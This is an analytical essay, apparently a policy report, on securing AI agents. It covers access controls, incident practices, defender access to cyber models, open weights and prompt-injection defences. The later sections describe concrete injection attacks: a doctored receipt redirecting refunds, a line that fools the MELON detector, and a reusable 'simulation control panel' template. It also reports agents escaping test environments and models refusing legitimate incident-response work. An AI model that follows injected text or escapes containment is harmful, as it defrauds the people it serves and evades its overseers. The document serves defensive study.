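| AC-6: access only for assigned tasks | The clerk can read orders and refund up to $200 | Access covers one customer's order and expires when the request closes |
| AC-6(7): regular review of privileges | A manager checks the clerk's access every quarter | The retailer also checks after any change of model, harness or connector |
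| AC-6(9): logging of privileged functions | The log shows who paid the refund and when | The log also shows the model version, the tool call and the message that prompted it |
| AC-6(10): no privileged functions for unprivileged users | Customers can't open the refund screen | Text from a customer can't set the destination card or raise the limit |

The first addition matters because an agent's task changes with every message. A clerk needs access to all orders because nobody can predict which customer will call next, and granting access for each call would be tedious. Software can grant an agent access to a single order in milliseconds. An injected instruction to collect other customers' addresses would then fail, because the agent could open only that order.

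The last row describes the doctored receipt almost exactly, since the hidden text makes the agent a confused deputy. AC-6(10) already forbids this, and the overlay would only have to explain that it can be done through a document. An assessor could test the rule by submitting a few doctored receipts and checking what the payment software does.

Still, the rules in the table don't determine whether a refund is deserved. If the agent judges damage from photographs, a customer with a convincing fake can get $150 back on the original card without breaking any of them. Fakes can fool human clerks too, but an agent can process far more claims in an afternoon than a clerk can.

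### Which standards are final

The general standards are finished, but much of the detail on agents has come more slowly.

| Document | Publisher | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, fifth revision | NIST | Final, 2020 |
| Control overlays for AI | NIST | Concept paper, August 2025; outline for predictive AI, January 2026 |
| Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI | NIST | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
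| Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | UK government | Final and voluntary, January 2025 |
| EN 304 223, baseline security requirements for AI | ETSI, a European standards body | Final, January 2026 |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Six agencies in five countries | Final guidance, April 2026 |
| CIS Controls | Center for Internet Security | Final; companion guides on agents and MCP planned for early 2026 |
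| Ten practices for incidents in training and evaluation | NIST, NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, October 2026; voluntary |

The profile is more general than the overlays. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists results that a security programme should achieve, such as managing access permissions, and a profile marks which of them matter most in a given situation. The draft profile for AI covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The retailer could use it to decide where to spend money, and its engineers could use an overlay to work out what to build.

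The European standard grew out of the British code and shares its 13 principles. Both assign duties by role. The retailer would probably count as both an operator and a developer, because it runs the refund agent and wrote its harness. One provision applies least privilege by limiting an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes a short list of security controls that many smaller companies use. Help Net Security's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence partner on new AI security guidance* describes two planned companions to that list. One covers the life cycle of agents, and the other the Model Context Protocol (MCP), including exposed credentials and unapproved connections. CIS's partners, Astrix and Cequence, sell products for these problems, so a company should check whether a recommended safeguard requires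 buying one.

### The ten practices of October 2026

The most detailed attempt to apply existing security standards to AI agents is a set of ten practices, arranged in five stages, that NIST, NSA and CISA released on 16 October. The agencies were responding to disclosures over the summer by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

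The first preparation practice covers technical controls. Operators should run agents on single-use machines so that an agent can't leave anything behind for the next one. They should send all network traffic through a monitored gateway, ideally limited to a short list of approved addresses, and watch for ways an agent might copy a model's weights. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The second practice covers people, and includes drills, severity scores, independent auditors, and a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has attacked them.

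**Detect.** Operators should monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors. Johnson notes that the agencies warn against relying solely on other AI systems for monitoring. Following that advice would be a real change, because Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI to watch their models during tests. People can't read all the monitoring data, but they can investigate a sample of it and every serious alert.

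**Respond.** *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists collecting, retaining and analysing evidence as its fifth practice, and stopping the unwanted activity as its sixth. These can conflict, because switching off a machine may erase the contents of its memory, while leaving it running gives the agent more time. The retailer could do both by cancelling the refund agent's credentials and cutting its connections, but keeping the machine on for investigators.

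**Recover.** Before restarting an agent, operators should verify that containment works and strengthen it. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to hear about the risks before they decide. An engineer with a deadline may be too quick to restart.

**Report.** The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

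The agencies tagged most of their recommendations with codes from the Cybersecurity Framework. Of the ten measures under the first practice, eight carry such a code and a ninth cites NIST's incident response guide. The tenth, giving agents clear instructions about the scope of their task, has no reference. This is good evidence that the existing framework has a place for nearly all the recommendations.

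However, a framework can have a category for a measure without requiring it. Single-use machines, the search for hidden communication channels and the monitored gateway all carry the same code, PR.IR-01, which calls for protecting networks and environments from unauthorised access. A company could have met that goal and satisfied its auditor for years without doing any of the three. Companies can use the code to classify the new measures, but someone still had to work out that agents need them.

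The definitions also exclude the retailer's main problem, prompt injection. SI control incidents cover only uninstructed actions, and a footnote classes prompt injection as instruction. The practices would apply directly if the agent started refunding kettles without instruction, but the $900 refund would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for which the agencies point to the existing guides.

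### CISA's advice on faster containment

Six weeks later, on 30 November, CISA issued an alert about attackers who use agents, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The "frameworks" in the title are attack software packages, such as ARTEX and PentAGI, in which agents automate stages of an attack. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such packages at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

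CISA found that these packages let attackers move faster, pursue more victims and try more ways in, without changing the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. This is about the best testimony available to supporters of existing standards, because it comes from people who handled the cases. But it is hard to check because, as ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) points out, the alert contains no incident details. It also concerns attacks on ordinary networks, so it has little bearing on whether the old controls can handle a doctored receipt.

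The familiar preventive steps are to take systems off the internet where possible, patch the most dangerous flaws first, segment the network, and require phishing-resistant logins. They also include least privilege, which CISA applies to processes as well as people.

Attackers who use such packages trade stealth for speed, according to *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026). An intruder who tries hundreds of things an hour should be easy to notice, and CISA's advice on detection takes advantage of this. The agency wants defenders to keep central logs that an intruder can't alter, and to raise an alert on sudden bursts of activity, on security tools switching off and on, and on unusual outgoing connections.

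Noticing an intrusion helps only if someone can act on it. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, identifies advance authorisation as one of the main recommendations. The retailer's finance director might sign a page allowing the on-call engineer to suspend all refunds at any hour without asking anyone. The page could also authorise software to act, for example by pausing payments when refunds exceed five times the usual hourly rate.

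An attacker who learns the threshold for automatic shutdown can trigger one on purpose. On the busiest weekend of the year, a shutdown might cost the retailer more than a few fraudulent refunds would. A sensible rule would start with the least disruptive step, such as sending refunds above $50 to a person, and shut the service down only on stronger evidence. The retailer should also rehearse turning the service back on.

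Other agencies have given much the same advice. In September the NSA (2026) recommended basic cyber hygiene against attackers who use AI. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the FBI's director promoted a six-step programme called Countershift on 1 December. This agreement is more reassuring about what the standards recommend than about whether they work. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) describes many of CISA's recommendations as longstanding. If companies have had this advice for years and intruders still exploit the same weaknesses, rewording the advice won't fix them.

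### What the guidance leaves out

The October practices are voluntary and mainly intended for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though they "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. But when the NSA (2026) publicised them four days later, it strongly encouraged every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. The retailer would have trouble complying. It can limit the agent's network access and run drills, but it doesn't control the model's weights and is unlikely to have a team that studies how agents hide messages.

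In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) makes a stronger complaint, that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do want operators to accept reports from outsiders and coordinate with anyone affected, but those are tasks for the company whose agent caused the harm. If another company's agent broke into the web shop, the retailer would have to find out whose agent it was, then reach someone able to stop it and persuade them to keep the logs.

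Hugging Face's experience in July supports Parnes's view, because the company had to contain the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. A guide for victims could explain how to contact the large model providers in an emergency and what evidence to send them. It could also recommend setting up a model in advance that will analyse attack logs, since commercial models may refuse to do so.

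NIST seems to accept that this part is unfinished. It held a workshop on AI incidents in May, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists next tasks that include updating its general incident response guide and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Clarifying responsibilities would help the retailer more than the October practices do, because each of its six suppliers might assume that another one is handling the problem.

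Some risks also have no obvious control to extend. GovConExec lists five categories of risk from the six agencies' April guidance. Excessive privilege and bad configuration are old problems, and standards bodies have dealt with cascading failures and poor accountability in other systems. The fifth category, behaviour, includes misaligned objectives and deceptive outputs. Access controls can limit what a deceptive agent reaches, but they don't help an employee decide whether its summary of a receipt is honest. CyberScoop reports that the agencies acknowledge existing frameworks don't yet cover some risks unique to agents.

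### Slow standards and fast products

The fifth revision of SP 800-53 came out two years before ChatGPT. NIST proposed its AI overlays in 2025, so a company that put an agent to work that summer had to write its own version or do without. The company's model provider may release several models a year, and the agent's harness may change every week. The UK's AI Security Institute acknowledges in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk. It wants to develop best practice with companies first and let that inform formal standards later, without mandating any of it.

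Supporters of existing standards reply that security principles last longer than the products they apply to. A rule written for one model or one version of MCP might be useless within months, but least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in a 1975 paper, has remained useful through the arrival of personal computers, the web and the cloud. It is still the right place to start when securing a refund agent.

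I think the reply is sound but incomplete, because the retailer can't tell from a principle that it should review permissions whenever a connector's description changes.

Someone has to turn the principle into agent-specific instructions and keep them current. The principle could go in the standard, the instructions in an overlay that NIST revises often, and the settings in the retailer's own documents. The October practices already allow for this, since the agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out the practices.

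Annual audits can adapt in a similar way. An assessor could check whether the retailer reviewed the agent's permissions and reran its tests after each change during the year, instead of certifying one configuration. The findings would then remain informative after another update.

Public bodies can also move quickly. The October practices appeared about three months after the intrusion at Hugging Face, but they are voluntary, and binding rules take far longer. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. CISA missed the deadline for the detailed rule and, as of July 2026, expected to finish it in September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). In November, the rule was still waiting for White House review, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA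 Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

The retailer can make some of the voluntary guidance binding before NIST finishes the overlay by writing that guidance into its contracts. For example, it could require the payment company to name a contact who can stop payments at night. However, a large supplier may refuse to negotiate with a small retailer.

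## The case for giving selected defenders the strongest models first

A contract can oblige the retailer's payment company to install patches quickly, but a patch exists only after someone has found the flaw. If a defender finds it first, the software's maker can repair it before anyone attacks, whereas a criminal who finds it first can attack any company running the software until somebody notices. AI models have made flaws much easier to find, so Anthropic and OpenAI argue that vetted defenders should get the most capable models first.

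A hacking contest offers a small example of why it helps for defenders to find flaws first. Contestants at Pwn2Own win money by breaking into popular software through flaws its makers don't know about. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two days before the Berlin event, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that researchers had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. The contestants may have had other reasons, but the patch had probably closed the hole they meant to use. If so, several teams had found the same flaw independently, and criminals could have found it too.

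The labs expect the lead to be short. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would match its restricted model within 6 to 12 months and might release their versions without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic wants defenders to fix the most important software before then.

### Who gets in

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to share Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software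 many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

It might qualify now, because in October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider scheme with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis and is open to individuals as well as organisations. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. Red Team Access is for teams that break into systems with the owner's permission. The target there is two weeks, but Anthropic is running late because of high demand. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Applicants also have to secure their own accounts, and from 15 December even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant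 logins and forbid long-lived API keys.

OpenAI has put more weight on checking who the user is than on limiting what the model can do, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in web software. GPT-5.5 refuses by default and offers a scanner instead, but for a verified defender it writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. If the defender then asks it to attack a live website, it declines. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group, carries out that request.

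Getting into the programme doesn't guarantee much help with advanced work. In August OpenAI split the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in testing, the upper tier's model responded to 95% of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, while the lower tier's responded to 2% and the version without special access to 1.5%.

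Both companies also let defenders benefit from a model without controlling it. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers receive the list of flaws but can't tell the model to write an exploit for one. OpenAI similarly lets security companies build its models into their products. This is probably the most useful form of access for the retailer, which has a web shop to check and no team of exploit writers.

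### Many flaws, few repairs

In the first weeks, the roughly 50 original partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those two categories. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

Anthropic has also scanned open-source projects itself, and it publishes running totals of the findings. The totals for 2 November show how many findings had not led to a repair.

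| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reported flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, and some of those may be false alarms. It may also have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it says human review limits how many findings it can report, and in May several maintainers asked it to slow down.

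OpenAI's programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, does more of the work before contacting a maintainer. Security researchers remove duplicates, confirm each flaw, and develop and test a fix. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 858 findings across 41 projects and 263 finished patches, of which maintainers have accepted 143. That is 17% of the findings, a somewhat better rate than Anthropic's, but on a much smaller and perhaps easier set. It is also over half of the finished patches, which suggests that maintainers can deal with a tested fix much more easily than with another bug report.

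Two critics doubt that the finds are as impressive as Anthropic suggests. One of them, Schneier, denies in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Mozilla's results are evidence against the first claim, since it found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox. However, that compares two Anthropic models, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Schneier's complaint that almost nothing had been patched is better supported.

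In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the public record on behalf of the security company VulnCheck. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic's outside reviewers found a similar gap in May, confirming the high or critical rating for 62.4% of the findings they checked. The headline totals therefore overstate the danger, though thousands of serious flaws would remain after a correction of that size.

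Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company lowered some of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates. The number of accepted patches is a better measure of progress than the number of findings.

### Lightwell and Athena

Two other projects focus on fixing open-source software. IBM and Red Hat are investing $5 billion in Project Lightwell, which aims to speed up fixes and make them less dependent on long upgrade cycles, according to CX Today. If the retailer's web shop uses a three-year-old version of a library and the maintainer fixes a flaw only in the newest one, the retailer may put off upgrading because it might break the checkout page. A patch made for the old version would fix the flaw without the upgrade. NVIDIA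 notes that Lightwell's patches carry digital signatures, which would let the retailer check who issued a patch and whether anyone had altered it.

Athena is a coalition led by Chainguard, which sells secured open-source software. Its members use AI to find flaws in open-source projects and coordinate the repairs. Athena resembles Glasswing more than Lightwell does, although Glasswing is built around one company's restricted model. The three could complement each other, with Glasswing or Athena finding a flaw and Lightwell getting the fix to companies on older versions. But all three could also report the same bug to the same maintainer. Brian Gracely of Red Hat told CX Today that customers will probably be unsure at first which of the many options to pick.

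None of these projects can do much about the shortage of maintainers. A Linux Foundation and Harvard study cited in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) found that in 94% of the widely used projects it examined, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Someone who knows the code still has to decide whether a patch breaks anything, so a model that writes more patches gives that person more to review.

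### Hurried patching and the November outages

Once a maintainer releases a fix, every company that uses the software has to install it. Attackers can also read the fix and work out what it repairs. Early access therefore gives the software's maker a head start but does very little for a retailer that uses it, because the retailer can't start patching until the fix is released. Companies also have more patches to install. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, contained more than five times the usual number. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP warned that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them, according to CyberScoop.

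Patching too quickly is also risky. In mid-November 2026, a run of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), linked the outages to AI indirectly, because organisations are rushing to patch flaws that AI has found and rushed changes can cause failures. The evidence for this link is strong only for the NSA's outage, which the director of national intelligence attributed to such patching. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, and neither the government nor the companies saw evidence that the outages were connected.

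Even one such case matters, because British advice is now to install patches within hours. If a bad patch takes the retailer's checkout offline on a Saturday, the loss is immediate, while the flaw it repairs might never have been exploited. The retailer can reduce the risk by installing the patch on a few servers first, watching them for an hour, and keeping the old version ready. This takes preparation, which a small company may find harder than getting access to a model.

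### Proofs that exclude a kind of flaw

It would be better to need fewer patches. On 22 October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs enormous numbers of strange inputs.

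Testing of this kind can only try some of the possible inputs. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. A proof covers every input within its limits. Someone first states a property precisely, such as "this program never crashes on a file below a certain size". The model then writes a step-by-step argument that the code has this property, and a small separate program checks each step.

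It is safe to let a language model write the proof because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Nobody has to read the result, which helps because Claude wrote 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

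The retailer's refund agent could benefit directly because it has to open files from strangers. A customer might send a receipt image designed to exploit a memory error in the library that displays it and take over the machine, regardless of how the language model interprets the text. This attack is impossible if a proof rules out such errors for the way the retailer uses the library.

But the proofs are narrow. They cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one kind of processor (RISC-V) running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The retailer's servers probably use a different kind of processor, so their compiled code would need separate proofs. The proofs also rule out only crashes and similar failures. One of Mythos Preview's most serious finds was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library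 on billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. A program can accept a forged certificate without crashing. To rule that out, someone would have to define a valid certificate and prove that the library accepts nothing else.

### The argument for open models

Supporters of open-weight models think that restricted access leaves defenders dependent on a few companies, and their best evidence comes from Hugging Face. In July the company needed to analyse the logs of the agents that had broken into its systems. It first tried leading commercial models, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen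 credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

Red Hat argues from this case that defenders can't choose which tools attackers use, so a rule that limits defenders to a few approved models may restrict only the people who obey it. It adds that researchers can inspect an open-weight model for weaknesses but have to take a closed one largely on trust. Red Hat also points out that the models behind the July intrusion were proprietary, and that an open-weight model helped with the cleanup. It compares the dispute with the early years of Linux, when sceptics thought that only closed development could produce software reliable enough for large companies.

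NVIDIA adds that a company can adapt an open model to its own systems and keep using it whatever happens to a supplier. Losing access to a supplier's model is a realistic worry. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A hospital abroad that relied on Mythos 5 to monitor its network would have needed a replacement immediately. NVIDIA accepts that people can misuse open models or remove their safeguards, but argues that keeping weights closed doesn't stop determined attackers. It wants strong safeguards, testing and rules against malicious use.

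The labs' verification programmes solve part of this problem. Anthropic's lowest tier now allows incident response, so a company in Hugging Face's position could do the analysis with Claude if it had enrolled beforehand. A company that applied on the day of an attack might wait two days, far longer than the agents in July needed to gain administrator access. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work, and it requires most participants to let it retain their data. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. This is sensible for any company that can afford the hardware, even if it has access to a closed model.

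### What open weights give attackers

The same qualities help criminals. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, close accounts and tighten its safeguards, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Toronto worm ran on such weights. Anthropic warned in May that if a company released a model like Mythos Preview without safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software far more cheaply.

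Red Hat and NVIDIA also draw a broader conclusion from the Hugging Face case than it supports. The company needed a model that would read attack logs, which is easier than discovering new flaws in a browser, and GLM-5.2 was good enough. This is a good reason not to ban existing open-weight models, but it doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the strongest model. Those weights would help attackers search for new flaws as much as they would help defenders. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

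The comparison with Linux is weak for a similar reason. Linux's developers can fix the flaws that attackers find by reading its source code, but publishing a model's weights helps attackers find flaws in everyone else's software, which the model's developers can't fix.

Open models still have an advantage when whoever finds a flaw can also fix it. The retailer can scan its own web shop with an open-weight model and fix what it finds the same week. An attacker with the same model gains more from software whose maintainers are slow to patch, or whose users never install the patches. Whether releasing a model helps defenders on balance therefore depends partly on how much old, unpatched software is in use.

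### Evidence that could decide the dispute

The case depends most on how long open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, because that lag determines the length of the defenders' head start. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that the lag has been shrinking. In the almost seven months between the launch of Glasswing and early November, maintainers patched about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported. If an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview appeared this winter, its users could search for the unpatched flaws. A lag of a few months would justify restricting access only if the labs and their partners repaired software much faster than they have so far.

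A direct test would be to run current open-weight models on the projects Anthropic has scanned and count how many of the same flaws they find. If GLM-5.2 finds most of them, keeping Mythos Preview from the public has protected little, and Schneier is closer to the truth than Anthropic. If it finds few, the restriction has given defenders useful extra time.

Anthropic's ledger could help show whether defenders used that time. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone confirm later that the details haven't changed. When a criminal exploits a flaw listed in the ledger, investigators could work out how long Anthropic had known about it and whether a patch was available. They would need to treat the dates with caution, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and had updated the ledger only in occasional batches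 when Garrity examined it. But Garrity has already found 18 flaws that someone else had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people do find the same flaws within months.

The last thing to measure is who is shut out. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and large companies are better at lobbying than water utilities. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had reached only about 200 by June. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers, which should help if they have staff to use it. Both labs could publish how many applicants they reject and how long each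 waits, by size and country. These figures would show, for example, whether grid operators in countries like Brazil are gaining access to Anthropic's highest tier, which requires a review involving the US government.

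## The case for changing how agents are built

Even if the retailer gets early access to the best flaw-finding model and installs every patch within hours, a customer can still send the refund agent a doctored receipt. No patch exists for this, because the agent's model reads the retailer's instructions and the customer's text through the same channel. Some researchers conclude that no list of controls can repair such a system. They would rather assume that strangers will sometimes fool the agent, and build it so that it can't do much harm when they do.

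Taken literally, this criticism of controls is too broad, since a limit on refunds is a control too. It is more useful to distinguish measures that work only if a model detects the attack from measures that still work when it doesn't.

### The same words can be honest or hostile

A filter that looks for malicious instructions has to rely on their wording, which may not reveal who wrote them. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, went through all 45 injected tasks in two widely used tests, AgentDojo and WASP, and found a plausible honest reason for each. One task tells a banking agent to move $30,000 in amounts below $10,000. That sounds like money laundering, but a customer might do it to stay under a daily transfer limit when making a down payment. At the retailer, "send the refund to a different card" could come from a fraudster or from a store manager helping someone whose card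 has expired.

Siu and colleagues therefore want four checks at every step an agent takes. The right-hand column applies them to the receipt.

| Check | Question | The doctored receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Source authorization | May the author of this instruction give it? | No. Customers may ask for refunds but may not set refund policy |
| Task alignment | Has someone with authority approved the agent's goal? | No. The retailer approved handling a claim, not paying $900 to a new card |
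| Action alignment | Does this action serve the agent's current goal? | Yes, if the agent has already adopted the receipt's goal |
| Data isolation | May this information go where the agent is sending it? | The check matters more if the attacker asks for other customers' addresses |

The third row shows why the checks have to work together. Once the agent has accepted a false goal, paying the money is a sensible way to pursue it.

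The framework's diagnosis is convincing, but it leaves engineers the hard part, which is keeping a reliable record of where each piece of text came from. The system needs this record to check the source of an instruction. Software outside the model has to keep it, because a model that has read everything as one stream can't supply it.

### Training and filtering

Most companies have started by trying to make the model itself resist attacks. Developers generate many injected instructions and train the model to ignore them. In one email test, this training cut an automated attack's success rate from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. Google DeepMind (2025) said at the time that no model was completely immune and that it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. Google also uses defences outside the model, including classifiers that look for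 injected text, removal of suspicious links, and requests for user confirmation.

Developers can easily overestimate such defences by testing them on a fixed set of old attacks, because a real attacker sees what fails and tries something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt in this way. In their main automated method, a language model proposed attack texts, a program scored the results, and the model rewrote the most promising ones. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Some of the defences dealt with jailbreaks; the table covers seven that dealt with prompt injection.

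| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard | Use a separate model to screen for attacks | Above 90% |
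| PIGuard | Also screens for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against fixed attacks, the first two had let through as little as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%.

The attack on MELON shows how attackers adapt to a defence. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, instructions in those results must have caused them. The attacker added a line telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore those instructions. The agent then did not repeat the tool calls in the second run, so MELON did not detect the attack.

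Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing resources and, in the tests of filters, access to the filter's confidence score. An ordinary criminal would have a harder time. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, so the retailer should probably run one. But it should give little weight to a vendor's success rate unless the testers were allowed to adapt their attacks.

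### What the contests found

In public contests, many people attack the same models, and the results have improved a great deal. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. When tested against a selected set of the strongest attacks, most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within ten tries.

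The next large contest focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants could see the agent's conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause, and they controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

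Those percentages average over skilled and unskilled attackers, and over easy and hard scenarios. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. A single template telling the model it was in a simulation with a control panel worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, so an attacker who breaks the strongest model can reuse many of the same attacks on the rest.

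The contest has become a regular event, with further rounds in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models do well in it. The Decoder reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

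Newer models aren't always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting the decline quietly under a reassuring headline. If the retailer upgrades its model to read receipts better, it should test for injection again.

### A swarm of attacking agents

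By this autumn, old attacks and human contestants had little success against the best Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked whether that meant the problem was nearly solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent finishes a task and the last tool result contains the attacker's text. In one, a student books a chemistry lesson, and the attacker wants the agent to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health app.

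Most tests use harmful goals, but a model might refuse those because they look harmful, even if it fails to detect that the instructions come from a stranger. A test with a harmless goal measures whether the model follows instructions only from the people it should obey. Such a test is well suited to the refund agent, since a refund to a new card also looks harmless, but it may overstate the danger of an injection that asks for something plainly destructive.

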